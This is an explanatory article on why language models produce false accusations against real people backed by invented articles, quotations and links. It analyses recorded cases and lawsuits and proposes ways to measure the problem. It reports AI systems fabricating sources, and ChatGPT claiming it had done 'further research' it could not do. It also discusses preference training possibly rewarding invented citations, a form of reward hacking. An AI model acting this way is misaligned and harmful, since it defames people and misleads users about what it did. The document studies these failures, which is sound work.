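# Why language models invent sources for damaging claims about people

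## Background: how a language model produces a citation

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes generate text that accuses real people of crimes or misconduct that never happened. Some of these accusations come with newspaper articles, quotations and links that do not exist. The Washington Post's *ChatGPT sometimes makes up facts* (2023) describes an early case. A lawyer doing a research study asked ChatGPT for a list of legal scholars who had sexually harassed someone. The answer falsely included a law professor and cited a Post article from March 2018. The professor said nobody had ever accused him of sexual harassment. The Post confirmed that it had never published such an article, according to The Independent's *ChatGPT cooks up fake sexual harassment scandal*.

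From here on, "accusation" means a claim that an identifiable person committed a crime or misconduct, where the claim would damage the person's reputation if people believed it.

### Writing a reference from memory

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The surrounding software picks a token, usually one of the more likely ones, adds it to the text and runs the model again. An answer of a few paragraphs takes several hundred repetitions, and the model generates any references in it the same way.

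Suppose an answer has just accused a professor of something and continues with "as reported in". Newspaper names often follow those words in the training text, so the model gives them most of the probability. After the newspaper's name, a date becomes likely, and then a headline that fits the accusation. With made-up numbers, the outlet might have a probability of 0.3, the year 0.2 given the outlet, and the month 0.1 given both. That exact combination would then appear in 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.006 of the answers, or 6 in 1,000. Most of the other answers would have a different outlet or date and look just as much like references. None of these probabilities measures whether the article exists.

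Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023), in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, point out that this is why false crime reports read like true ones. Real reports contain quotations and name reputable outlets, so text that imitates them does too. Models also make up plausible details about harmless subjects. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked three chatbots for the title of one author's doctoral dissertation. The chatbots, none of which searched the web, gave three different titles, all wrong.

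Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, had nine models write 108,000 computer science references and checked each field separately. When the strongest model had to give 15 references at a time, it got the authors right in 13.1% of them, the title in 40.2% and the identifier in 53.5%. All five fields were right in 8.0% of the references, compared with the roughly 0.4% expected if the fields had been right or wrong independently of one another. So the model seems to reproduce some references whole from memory and piece the rest together. The manual inspection in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) found references that combined a real journal with a title it never published, or put real surnames from the right field in an author list that belongs to no paper.

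Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* that when models invented references, they mostly made up new ones rather than copying invented ones already in print. The researchers removed one reference from each of 69 medical passages and asked the models to supply it. In 50 of the passages, the missing reference was itself an invented one that had been published. The models hardly ever reproduced those. The titles they gave resembled the published ones only weakly (0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1), and the identifiers matched in 0.1% of cases.

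Memory works better for things that many documents mention. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for scholarly references on 24 topics, some with millions of publications and some with fewer than 50. They scored the accuracy of the references from 0 to 1 and fitted this curve:

quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

P is the number of parameters in the model (the adjustable numbers inside it), S is the number of publications on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped function that keeps the result between 0 and 1. The other letters are fitted constants. In the middle of the curve, ten times as many publications add about 0.08 to the score. Ten times as many parameters add 0.22 to 0.24 in three of the four model families. Together, the two quantities account for 60% of the variance across the 16 models in the main fit. If the same pattern holds for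 people, which Smith and colleagues did not test, a senator's record should be fairly safe from invented sources, unlike a school principal's.

Cleaner training text would not remove the problem. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model fitted to text without a single error will still generate errors, because writing valid statements is at least as hard as telling valid statements from plausible wrong ones. Leaving out small correction terms, their bound is:

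rate of errors in generated text ≥ 2 × rate of errors in telling valid from invalid

If a model misclassifies 15% of such statements, at least about 30% of what it generates will be wrong. This bound matters most for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, we should expect a model trained only on that text to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Headlines about little-known people are similar, because a person's name doesn't predict the headline.

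### Searching first

Before the model starts writing, a system with search sends a query to a search engine, fetches some of the results and adds their text to the prompt along with the user's question. The model then uses this text to write an answer that links to the pages. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. A title in the prompt is much easier for the model to reproduce than one that appeared once in its training data, and the reader can open the links.

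But the model still writes the answer token by token, and in some systems it seems to write the links that way too. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested links from ten systems and looked up the dead ones in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. Depending on the system, between 3% and 13% of all links were dead and absent from the archive, so they had probably never existed. Of the dead links from OpenAI's deep research agent, 65% had once been real pages, as one would expect from a slightly outdated search index. None of the dead links from four other OpenAI models with search had ever been real pages. This suggests to Rao and colleagues that those links did not come from the search results, though they could not inspect the systems to confirm it.

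Where a model says a claim comes from can therefore differ from where checking shows it comes from. Search makes the two more likely to match but does not guarantee it.

### Stages of training

Developers train a language model in stages, and each stage is a possible cause of invented sources.

The first and largest stage is text prediction, or pretraining. The training software processes a very large collection of web pages, books and other documents. At each token, it compares the model's probabilities with the token that came next and adjusts the parameters to make that token more likely. The result is a base model. Henderson and colleagues note that a base model will generally not refuse to answer questions. If someone asks it what a certain person is accused of, the most likely continuation is an accusation, so the model produces one.

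All training after that is post-training. It usually begins with fine-tuning, in which the model learns to predict good answers that people have written to sample questions. These answers can include abstention, which means stating that one does not know or has no source. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes part of how abstention works inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. By default, a circuit pushes the model towards answering that it lacks the information. Signals that represent familiar names switch this circuit off. Sometimes this happens when the model recognises a name but has stored nothing else about it, and the model then gives a plausible but untrue answer. Anthropic's examples involve sport rather than crime, but it seems the same error could affect a person whose name appears widely online when details about them do not. Models also differ greatly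 in how often they abstain. In the tests by Topaz and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 declined to give a reference in 52.1% of its responses, while most of the 26 models never declined.

The next stage is preference training, in which a rater, who may be a person or another model, sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Since nobody can rate millions of answers by hand, developers often use these choices to train a reward model, a second model that scores any answer. The reward model can't learn what the rater overlooks. Naboulsi (2026) writes in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* that an invented citation looks exactly as supported as a real one to an evaluator who does not check. Such an evaluator sees only apparent support, which is how well sourced an answer looks to someone who hasn't opened the sources.

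In reinforcement learning, the model writes whole answers, a scorer grades them, and training makes the highly graded ones more likely. The scorer can be an automatic test, such as whether code runs, or it can be the reward model, which makes this step the second half of preference training. A scorer that never looks up sources cannot lower an answer's grade for citing an invented one. Some developers release a copy of the model after each training stage, which lets researchers measure what each stage changes.

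### Four ways a source can fail

A citation can be faulty in four ways. In each example below, a model accuses the mayor of Eastmere, a fictional town, of taking bribes.

1. The source does not exist. The model cites "Mayor charged over bribes", *Eastmere Courier*, 12 May 2021. The Courier's archive is complete and holds no such article.
2. The source exists but does not support the claim. The Courier did run an article about the mayor that day. It is about a new bridge.
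3. The source supports the claim, but about someone else. The article covers a bribery charge against the mayor of the next town.
4. Nobody can check the source. The Courier closed in 2022, its website went with it, and no library kept copies.

Only the missing article is an invented source, a term that also covers made-up quotations and links that never worked. The bridge article and the article about the other mayor are unsupported citations, which are real sources that the model cites for something they do not contain. The one about the other mayor is probably the most dangerous, because a hurried reader will find a mayor, a bribe and the right date in it and check no further. A program that only tests whether links open will pass both articles. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Are Citations Wrong?*, distinguish nine kinds of incorrect citation in scientific papers, and the models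 they tried as checkers did worst on the kinds that depend on meaning.

Sources that nobody can check need their own category, or they distort the count. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) includes a citation whose source went offline between the model's training and the test, which a careless checker would call invented. Rao and colleagues used a real browser to open 600 links that their program could not classify, and found that 89% were live or blocked only automated visitors.

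Citations that mix details from different real works are also hard to classify. One model in the medical study gave the correct title of an immunotherapy paper with the identifier of an economics paper. Topaz and colleagues count this as a partial match, not a fabrication. Naboulsi treats a wrong detail as a fabrication if it identifies a different real work. Both rules are defensible, but fabrication rates based on different rules are not comparable.

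### Invented sources and false claims

Whether the source exists and whether the claim is true are separate matters. *Citation Failure* (2025) draws a similar line between a response that is invalid and a response that is valid but badly cited. A model may correctly state that a politician has a fraud conviction and cite an article that no newspaper ran. It may also attach a false accusation to a perfectly real article. Here are made-up counts for 100 accusations:

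| | Source exists | Source invented |
|---|---|---|
| Claim true | 20 | 10 |
| Claim false | 30 | 40 |

Of these 100 accusations, 50 cite an invented source and 70 are false. A filter that blocked every answer with an invented source would let 50 accusations through, 30 of them false, so the false share would drop only from 70% to 60%. The filter would also block ten true accusations. Anyone who measures only invented sources, or only false accusations, will misjudge how a repair affects the other.

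Here, "invent" means only that the model produced a source that does not exist. It does not imply that the model did so on purpose. Henderson and colleagues give the same warning about "hallucinate" and "lie", and Naboulsi suspects that training rewards invented citations but does not claim that models are being deceptive. The same process produces both the nonexistent Post article and correct references to famous papers.

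Models also invent sources for dissertations and medical papers, so a collection of false accusations with invented sources does not show that accusations are special. That would require clustering, meaning a higher rate of invented sources for accusations than for otherwise similar harmless claims. Several things could cause the invention, and the clustering if it is real. The prompt may contain a citation cue, which is wording that asks for sources, quotations or links. News reports of crimes, which the model learned to imitate, tend to name their sources. Post-training may have made the model more likely to supply whatever the user requests, and raters may have preferred answers that appeared to have support. These causes can act together, but they need different fixes. A developer can reword a prompt in an afternoon, while correcting a fault in the raters' judgments requires collecting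 new judgments and training the model again.

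## Sorting the recorded cases

Most of what the public knows about language models inventing sources for accusations comes from a few cases in newspapers, blogs and court files. Some of these records include every question the user asked, while others give only the worst part of one answer. Asking the same questions about each case lets readers compare the cases and see where a record has gaps.

### A coding sheet

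1. Who first raised wrongdoing? The user may have mentioned it about this person, or asked for examples of wrongdoers in general. The model may also have brought it up in reply to a neutral question.
2. Did the user ask for sources? Look for a citation cue in every message before the source appears and copy it exactly, since small changes in wording can matter.
3. When did the source appear? It may have come in the same answer as the accusation, in a later answer, or never.
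4. What was wrong with the source? It may not exist, it may not support the claim, it may be about someone else, or there may be no way to check it.
5. Was search on? Without search, the model had only its memory and the user's messages to work from.
6. Who checked? A journalist who searched a newspaper's archive is better evidence than a complaint that no court has tested.

If an answer cites several sources, each gets its own entry. Any question the record does not settle is marked "not known".

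### The "R.R." transcript

The fullest record is a transcript the law professor Eugene Volokh published in March 2023 in *Large Libel Models*, on The Volokh Conspiracy. Volokh asked ChatGPT twelve questions about a real man, whom he calls R.R. to keep the false claims out of search results for the man's name. He first thought he was using GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, but it was GPT-3.5.

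Volokh first asked, "What was R.R. accused of?" The question presupposes an accusation, and Volokh and a coauthor had in fact publicly accused R.R. of arranging a scheme to obtain court orders by fraud. ChatGPT described such a scheme, then added that R.R. had pleaded guilty to a federal crime in 2019. Volokh had not mentioned a prosecution and knows of none. The first entry on the sheet therefore combines a real accusation raised by the user with a false guilty plea added by the model.

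ChatGPT gave no source for the plea. When Volokh asked for more about it, ChatGPT added details such as an investigation by the Justice Department and the FBI, again without a source. He then asked for the case number, which ChatGPT declined to give because it had no access to current legal records. It still treated the case as real and suggested where he could look it up.

Volokh first asked the model for its source in his fourth question. ChatGPT changed the date of the plea to 2018, added a second crime and cited Reuters, The Washington Post and a Justice Department press release. Volokh asked for the web address of the press release, and the model answered that it could not find one. When he asked for quotations, it produced three, from The Guardian, Reuters and The Washington Post, all dated December 2018. He asked for more of the Reuters story, and it supplied a whole paragraph. Near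 the end, it listed an indictment in Arizona among its documents and named a second man as a defendant. Volokh searched for the quotations and for any record of the prosecution and found neither. The second man's indictment appears to be false too.

The rest of the sheet records that the user asked for sources, the model gave them in answers after the accusation, the quotations do not exist, search was off, and Volokh did the checking. The quotations cannot have led the model to claim there was a guilty plea, because it had not written them yet.

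It is less clear why the model would invent quotations but not a case number or a web address. One guess is that post-training had taught ChatGPT to decline requests that sound like database or web searches, whereas a request for a quotation sounds like an ordinary writing task. One transcript isn't enough to test this guess. The transcript does show that a coder should ignore the model's description of its own work, because ChatGPT wrote three times that it had done further research when it had no means of doing any.

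Volokh at first reported similar false answers after entering only R.R.'s name in a new session. A colleague suggested that his earlier questions might have influenced the result. When she entered the name herself, no guilty plea appeared, and he deleted the report. So we can't tell from the transcript what a neutral question would have produced.

Volokh then tried GPT-4, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Correction re*. One prompt asked which scandals had involved law professors and told the model to cite and quote newspaper articles. The answer began with a real controversy, which it seemed to describe correctly, but then added an accusation that he could not find anywhere. Although another prompt asked for articles, with quotations, about at least six real crimes by real law professors, at least four of the six items in the answer seemed to be entirely made up.

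### Missing articles

Volokh was also the user in the case of Jonathan Turley, the law professor whom ChatGPT falsely accused, citing a nonexistent Washington Post article. According to the Washington Post, Volokh asked whether sexual harassment by professors had been a problem at American law schools, and added, "Please include at least five examples, together with quotes from relevant newspaper articles." ChatGPT gave five examples. Three appeared to be false, and the articles they cited, attributed to the Post and other well-known newspapers, did not exist.

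This prompt asked for at least five examples of wrongdoers, with quotations, and did not name Turley. A model that has only two well-documented examples in memory cannot reach five without inventing some, so the minimum may have contributed as much as the request for quotations. The model produced the accusation and the source in the same answer. Four days after the date in the invented citation, the Post ran an article that mentioned Turley, but he appeared in it only to talk about a former student.

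The following week, Post reporters asked two systems the same question. The free version of ChatGPT declined to answer. Microsoft's Bing, which searched the web, repeated the accusation and cited, among other sources, an opinion piece in which Turley described ChatGPT's false accusation against him. The piece was real but contradicted the claim, so this case should be recorded separately, as an unsupported citation.

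In the case of US senator Marsha Blackburn, the user named the crime. Blackburn (2025) complained to Google that when its model Gemma was asked whether anyone had accused her of a specific sexual crime, it answered with a false story and then generated links to supposed news articles. Some links led to error pages and others to unrelated articles. The unrelated articles are unsupported citations. The error pages are probably invented sources, though Blackburn does not mention searching web archives to check whether the pages once existed.

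The question Senator Marsha Blackburn quotes contains no citation cue, but her letter does not reproduce the whole exchange, so a later message might have asked for links. A follow-up from her office, *Blackburn Holds Google’s Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (2025), describes the links as a response to the quoted question. If this is correct, Gemma supplied them without being asked. The follow-up also reports that Gemini, Google's main chatbot model, did not make the accusation when asked the same question. *U.S. senator says Google AI model hallucinated sexual assault allegations about her* (Nusca, 2025) reports Google's reply that it had built Gemma for developers and researchers and had not meant it for factual questions. Blackburn suspects bias against conservatives. Testing that would require asking the same question about many politicians from both parties.

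Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, alleges a much longer series of false accusations by Google's AI products. *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026), the Delaware court's opinion, lists 22 statements from August to October 2025. Starbuck says the answers cited invented articles from well-known outlets, with headlines and web addresses, and that readers could discover the invention only by clicking, according to *Lawsuit Accuses Google’s AI of Fabricating News Articles That Never Existed* from Mediaite, one of the outlets he names. Google said it could not reproduce the results in its consumer products, according to Fox Business' *Robby Starbuck on why he sued Google*.

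Most of the sheet stays empty here because the opinion gives the dates and content of the answers but not the questions. Extracts from the complaint in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Activist Robby Starbuck Alleges Massive Defamation by Google AI* (2025) describe users who asked about Starbuck and received a false "biography", which suggests that at least some of the questions were neutral. However, Volokh distinguishes people who might have believed the answers from people who already knew about the problem and were investigating it. An investigator is more likely to ask directly about crimes. The complaint also cites Gemini's "admission" that Google had designed it to damage people like Starbuck. Volokh does not regard such statements as evidence, and ChatGPT's "further research" about R.R. is not evidence for much the same reason.

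### Real sources, or none

In other cases, a model made a false accusation without inventing an article to support it. In May 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl wanted a summary of a new lawsuit by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group, against Washington State's attorney general. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024), written in its own defence, describes two conversations that day. In one, Riehl pasted in parts of the legal complaint, and ChatGPT summarised them correctly. In the other, he gave only the document's web address and asked for the accusations against the defendant. The model first replied that it had no access to the internet. After more questions, it produced a summary in which Mark Walters, a radio host, was the defendant and was accused of embezzlement. Walters was not a party to the suit and had nothing to do with the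 alleged wrongdoing.

The lawsuit was real but ChatGPT made up its contents, so this counts as an unsupported citation. The two conversations are useful to compare because they involved the same user, day and document. In one, the prompt included the document's text, which the model could summarise. In the other, the user gave the document's address, which contained little more than the foundation's initials, a date and the word "Complaint", and the model had limited knowledge of events after 2021.

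James Keene, an author and former FBI operative, is suing Google over its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with its search results. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports his allegation that in May 2025 an Overview falsely claimed he was serving a life sentence and attributed the claim to Wikipedia. He says the Wikipedia article contained no such claim. He also alleges that a question about his net worth produced the answer that his name belonged to a criminal, although the question did not suggest wrongdoing.

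Jeffery Battle, who uses the name "The Aerospace Professor", sued Microsoft because Bing had confused him with another man. According to BCLP's *AI and Your Business Libel Risks*, his complaint quotes a Bing summary that began with him and continued with the criminal record of a man called Jeffrey Leon Battle. The summary linked to the other man's Wikipedia page, which was real and may well have supported the sentence about the conviction, but Bing applied that sentence to the wrong person.

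A man in Norway asked ChatGPT who he was, and it falsely answered that he had killed his children. BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children* gives his question as "Who is" followed by his name. The question did not mention crime or ask for sources, and the published parts of the answer cite none. They include some accurate information, such as the approximate age gap between his sons. ChatGPT stopped producing the false story after an update that let it search the web for people, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI faces GDPR complaint over ChatGPT's defamatory AI hallucinations*. The digital rights group noyb, which represents him, attributes the change to search, but OpenAI had also updated the model.

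### How the courts ruled

To win a defamation case in the United States, a plaintiff must generally show that the defendant communicated a false and damaging statement to someone else and was at fault. A public figure must prove actual malice, meaning the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

Walters lost on 19 May 2025, before trial. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes the Georgia court's reasons at length. Riehl had seen OpenAI's warnings about mistakes and had received fictional answers before. The court concluded that a reasonable user in his position would not have taken the output as fact without checking it. Riehl himself did not believe it. He had the real complaint and established within about an hour and a half that the summary was wrong. ABA Journal notes that he never published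 the summary. The court also found no negligence or actual malice by OpenAI, and Walters conceded that he had suffered no actual damages.

This makes the ruling a poor guide to cases with more trusting readers. Inforrm argues that the court's view of what a reasonable user believes may become harder to defend as people come to rely on AI for everyday and professional decisions. An invented newspaper quotation could also make a reader more likely to believe an answer, but Riehl's case did not test that.

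On 24 July 2026, Judge Adams allowed Starbuck's case to continue. Google had asked for dismissal before the parties had gathered evidence, when a court must accept the plaintiff's factual allegations as true. Google relied on Walters's defeat in Georgia. Adams answered that Delaware law does not require a plaintiff to show that readers believed the statement, and that the Georgia court had ruled only after seeing evidence of what Riehl knew. Adams's court also had no evidence yet about which disclaimers Google's users had seen.

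Invented sources had a small part in the decision. Courts have held that fabrication can support a finding of actual malice, and Adams counted the allegation about fabricated sources in Starbuck's favour. Adams gave more weight to Starbuck's letters to Google's legal department, which Starbuck says the company received before the 22 statements appeared, and to the chatbot's alleged admission. The judge was unwilling to disregard that admission before the parties had gathered evidence, which is a more generous approach than Volokh's. Starbuck still has to prove all of these allegations.

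Keene's case again raised the question of whether users believe AI output. In January 2026 Google argued that its disclaimers meant ordinary users would not take AI Overviews as fact, according to Mealey's *Google* (2026). In September a federal judge in Illinois let part of the case proceed and treated whether a disclaimer was present as a disputed fact, Bot Mutiny reports. Keene must prove actual malice. On 14 October he filed an amended complaint alleging that the Overviews still contained false statements about him in late September.

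No court has ruled on the substance of Battle's claims. In *Battle v. Microsoft Corporation* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland sent the dispute to a private arbitrator because Battle had accepted an arbitration clause with his Microsoft account. The Norwegian case is a privacy complaint rather than a defamation suit. noyb (2025) filed it with Norway's data protection authority, relying on the European privacy rule that personal data must be accurate, so the argument does not depend on whether anyone believed the answer.

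Two later disputes fall outside the definition of an accusation used here because they concern companies, but the failures are similar. In 2026 a Munich court held Google responsible for an AI Overview that confused two publishers with firms suspected of fraud. *Google Found Responsible for AI-Generated Search Results* explains that the searches contained the word "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. A coder who saw only the final query would record that the user had raised wrongdoing. In the other dispute, a Minnesota company alleges that Google's AI falsely reported that the state's attorney general had sued the company, and cited sources that did not support this. According to Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era*, the company says that customers cancelled contracts as a result. A federal court returned the case to the state courts in January 2026.

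### The cases side by side

The table leaves out the two company cases and lists Bing's answer about Turley separately. "Alleged" marks entries that rest on the plaintiff's claims.

| Case | Who first raised wrongdoing | Did the user ask for sources? | When the source appeared | What was wrong with it | Search | Who checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R.R., ChatGPT | User, about a real accusation; the model added a guilty plea | Yes, after the plea | Later answers | Quotations do not exist | Off | Volokh |
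| Turley, ChatGPT | User, about law schools in general | Yes | Same answer | Article does not exist | Probably off | Volokh and The Washington Post |
| Turley, Bing | User, with the same question | Yes | Same answer | Real article that denies the claim | On | The Washington Post |
| Blackburn, Gemma | User, who named a crime | Not in the question she quotes | Apparently the same answer | Error pages and unrelated articles | Not known | Blackburn |
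| Starbuck, Google AI (alleged) | Not known | Not known | Not known | Articles do not exist | Not known | Starbuck |
| Walters, ChatGPT | User, about an unnamed defendant | No, he supplied one | Before the accusation | Real lawsuit, invented contents | Off | Riehl |
| Keene, AI Overviews (alleged) | The system, at least once | Not known | Same answer | Real Wikipedia article that does not support the claim | On | Keene |
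| Battle, Bing (alleged) | Apparently the system | Not known | Same answer | Real page about another man | On | Battle |
| Norwegian man, ChatGPT | Model | No | Never, in the published parts | No source | Probably off | The man himself |

Four of the nine rows involve articles, links or quotations that do not seem to exist. The user's question is known in three of these. In all three the user mentioned wrongdoing before the model did, and in two the user also asked for quotations. The Norwegian man's question neither mentioned wrongdoing nor asked for quotations, and the answer made a false accusation but, as far as has been reported, cited no source for it. This fits the idea that an accusation and its source can have separate causes, with one part of a prompt leading the model to describe wrongdoing and another leading it to supply evidence.

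Search seems to matter too. In all three rows where it was on, the system cited a real page and misused it. *Large Libel Models*, Volokh's running list at Reason, may show a similar shift. The eighth and ninth AI libel suits he counts in US courts allege mischaracterisation rather than outright invention.

These patterns are weak because the rows differ in too many ways. Every known request for quotations used Volokh's wording from March 2023. Both invented-source cases that followed such a request involved ChatGPT, probably without search, so the table can't separate the effect of the request from that of an old model with no access to the web. Blackburn's case may also be a counterexample, if Gemma supplied links without being asked. The cases are not independent either. Volokh was the user in two of them, Bing repeated an accusation that was in the news because of ChatGPT, and the Starbuck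 and Blackburn cases both involve Google models.

More cases like these would not show how often models invent sources for accusations, because calculating that rate requires the total number of accusations the models wrote, including those with real sources and those with none. Showing that invented sources cluster around damaging claims would require the same count for similar harmless claims. Complaints provide neither count. The free version of ChatGPT declined to answer when the Post repeated Volokh's question, and we know of that refusal only because a journalist was testing the system. Large collections of cases also lack these counts. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) drew 9,705 entries from three databases of AI incidents, all of them publicly reported and each represented by one news article.

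Accusations are also more likely to be reported than harmless inventions, because someone has to see the answer, realise that it is false and care enough to tell a journalist or a lawyer. An article missing from a newspaper's archive makes the falsehood easier to prove and the story more striking, so accusations with invented sources may be more likely to reach the public than other accusations. The Washington Post mentions a harmless case in passing, in which a chatbot recommended the researcher Kate Crawford to a journalist as a source and supported this with a fake article title, date and quotations. Even if models invented sources equally often for every subject, a collection of complaints would consist almost entirely of accusations.

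## Testing whether invented sources cluster around accusations

No published study appears to have compared accusations with harmless claims, so clustering is still a hypothesis. It can be written as an inequality:

P(invented source | accusation) > P(invented source | matched harmless claim)

The vertical bar means "given". The left side is the share of accusations that come with at least one invented source, and the right side is the same share for harmless claims. "Matched" means the harmless claims resemble the accusations in other factors that could affect the sources, such as how well known the person is, whether the claim is true and whether the user asked for sources.

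Unless the accusations and the harmless claims are about similarly well-known people, a gap in invented sources could have nothing to do with accusation. *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (2026) reports such a gap between two data protection laws. Researchers asked three freely available models, in Arabic and English, which article of a law covered a given matter. In both languages, the models were nearly perfect on the European Union's law but made up most of their citations to the Saudi law, and 91% of the made-up citations came with high confidence. The Saudi questions included traps such as repealed articles, but the amount of text about each law probably matters too. Someone who compared accusations against school principals with harmless facts about presidents could find just as large a gap because less has been written about the principals.

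### Three ways to count

Researchers can divide the number of inventions by the questions they asked, the answers they got or the citations in those answers. Refusals can make these rates disagree, as in this made-up example:

| | Harmless questions | Questions about wrongdoing |
|---|---|---|
| Questions asked | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Answers that make the claim | 950 | 400 |
| Answers with at least one invented source | 190 | 120 |
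| Citations in all answers | 1,900 | 2,000 |
| Invented citations | 228 | 200 |
| Rate per question | 19% | 12% |
| Rate per answer | 20% | 30% |
| Rate per citation | 12% | 10% |

The model makes the claim in only 40% of its responses about wrongdoing, but then cites five sources each time instead of two. Invented sources are less common for accusations when counted per question, more common per answer that makes the claim, and slightly less common per citation. The definition of clustering uses the rate per answer. The rate per question is more relevant to someone worried about what chatbots tell strangers about them, and the rate per citation to a reader deciding whether to trust a particular link.

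Real models differ in the same way. In the medical reference tests by Topaz and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 invented references at the lowest rate per question of all 26 models, 10.2%. But it declined about half the time, and 21.3% of the references it gave were invented. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely declined and invented 13.0% of its references, so it did worse than Opus 4.8 per question but better per answer.

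*HALOGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025) reports both the share of prompts a model answers (the response ratio) and the average share of false items in those answers (the hallucination score). One of its tasks asked 14 older models for references supporting false claims, such as that chloroquine cures coronavirus. GPT-4 answered 48% of these prompts, and about a third of its references did not exist. Alpaca 7B, a much smaller model, answered 3%, and 72% of its references did not exist. If the hallucination score were averaged over all prompts, including unanswered ones, Alpaca would look like the safest model in the test.

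The rate per answer also has a weakness, because it leaves out questions the model declines. If the model declines to discuss wrongdoing mainly when asked about little-known people, its remaining answers about wrongdoing would concern better-known people than its harmless answers do, even though the researchers matched the questions. One remedy is to add a comparison limited to names for which the model answered both the question about wrongdoing and the harmless one.

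A response such as "I know of no such accusation" needs a separate column because it is neither a refusal nor an accusation.

### What selective reporting does to the numbers

Reported cases can make invented sources seem to cluster around accusations even when they don't. Suppose chatbots give 1,000,000 harmless answers and 10,000 accusatory ones, and 5% of each group cite invented sources. That makes 50,000 harmless cases and 500 accusatory ones. If people report 1 in 10,000 of the harmless cases and 1 in 10 of the accusatory ones, because the accused have more reason to complain, the public hears of 5 harmless cases and 50 accusatory ones. Accusations then make up 91% of the reported cases but 1% of the actual ones.

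The reported cases could even make invented sources seem more common in accusatory answers when they are actually less common. If only 1% of the accusatory answers in the example had invented sources, there would be 100 inventions and 10 reports, still twice as many reports as for harmless answers. To correct for this, we would have to know how much more likely people are to report an invented source when it supports an accusation. In the example they are 1,000 times as likely, but nobody has measured the real figure.

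Harmless inventions do occasionally come to light. *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era* (2024) describes how a website quoted its co-author Reuben Binns on whether an AI-generated Hagrid might appear in future Harry Potter films, in words that a language model had apparently made up. Binns learned of the quotation only because someone pointed him to the article, and most people in his position would not have published an account of it.

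Incident databases rely on the same press coverage, and one article can mention several systems. Popchanovska and colleagues note that the record of the Norwegian man's case was labeled as involving a product restriction, although the restriction mentioned in its article applied to Apple's news summaries.

### Baseline rates for ordinary questions

An audit avoids selective reporting because researchers choose the questions in advance and check every answer. Several audits give baseline rates of invented sources for subjects other than accusations.

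The largest audit of news answers is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters put the same 30 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, in 14 languages. Journalists rated 2,709 answers and found significant sourcing problems in 31%. Gemini had them in 72% of its answers, and the others in 15% to 24%. Sourcing problems include unsupported citations and answers that cite nothing, as well as invented links, so the rate of invented sources is presumably much lower. Of the 1,053 answers that contained quotations, 12% had significant problems with them. Some quotations appeared to be entirely made up, while others were altered or attributed to the wrong speaker.

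The assistants refused only 17 of 3,113 questions, so rates per question and per answer are almost the same. Every prompt asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which is a mild cue to cite sources. The audit therefore can't show how the assistants answer without that cue.

These data could almost be used to test for clustering. Some of the 30 questions concerned disputed conduct by politicians, while others were harmless, such as how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. Each question received about 90 answers. But the published figures for individual questions exclude sourcing problems. They show other significant problems in 40% of answers about whether Viktor Orbán is a dictator and 9% of answers about the World Cup. The EBU could also calculate the rate of invented links for each question. Its companion guide, *News Integrity in AI Assistants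 Toolkit* (2025), already distinguishes nonexistent links from real sources that don't support the claim. It gives the example of a nonexistent Wikipedia article about European Union enlargement, which ChatGPT cited when asked whether Türkiye is a member. Because the questions differ in many other ways, the results of a reanalysis would be suggestive at best.

In February 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested eight AI search tools on a simpler task. According to CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, the researchers gave each tool excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for the headline, publisher, date and link. A Google search found every article within its first three results, but the AI tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly. Grok 3 gave 154 citations across 200 prompts that led to error pages, though some of those pages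 may once have existed.

In a more recent audit of Google's AI Overviews, *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries*, Petrova (2026) reports that one in nine claims was not supported by the cited sources. That figure counts unsupported claims, so it is of little use for estimating how often Overviews cite pages that do not exist.

Models invent sources much more often when they work from memory and the user demands a complete reference. Topaz and colleagues found an invented reference in 55.4% of responses across all 26 models, and in 35.3% of responses from the five models released in 2026. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites research that found no consistent decline in invented legal citations over eight generations of ChatGPT models. GPT-5.1 produced more of them than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024.

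The baseline rate of invented sources depends heavily on the model, the task and whether search is on. If a study found invented sources behind 35% of accusations, we couldn't call that high without knowing the rate for harmless questions put to the same model in the same way.

Only one of these baselines would ideally come from facts about people, and a small benchmark provides them. *MonperrusBench* (Monperrus, 2026) tested 29 models on the biography of its author, who could recognise errors that no archive would reveal. The benchmark has one subject and was not designed to compare accusations with harmless claims, but other volunteers could use the same method.

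### The Apertus test

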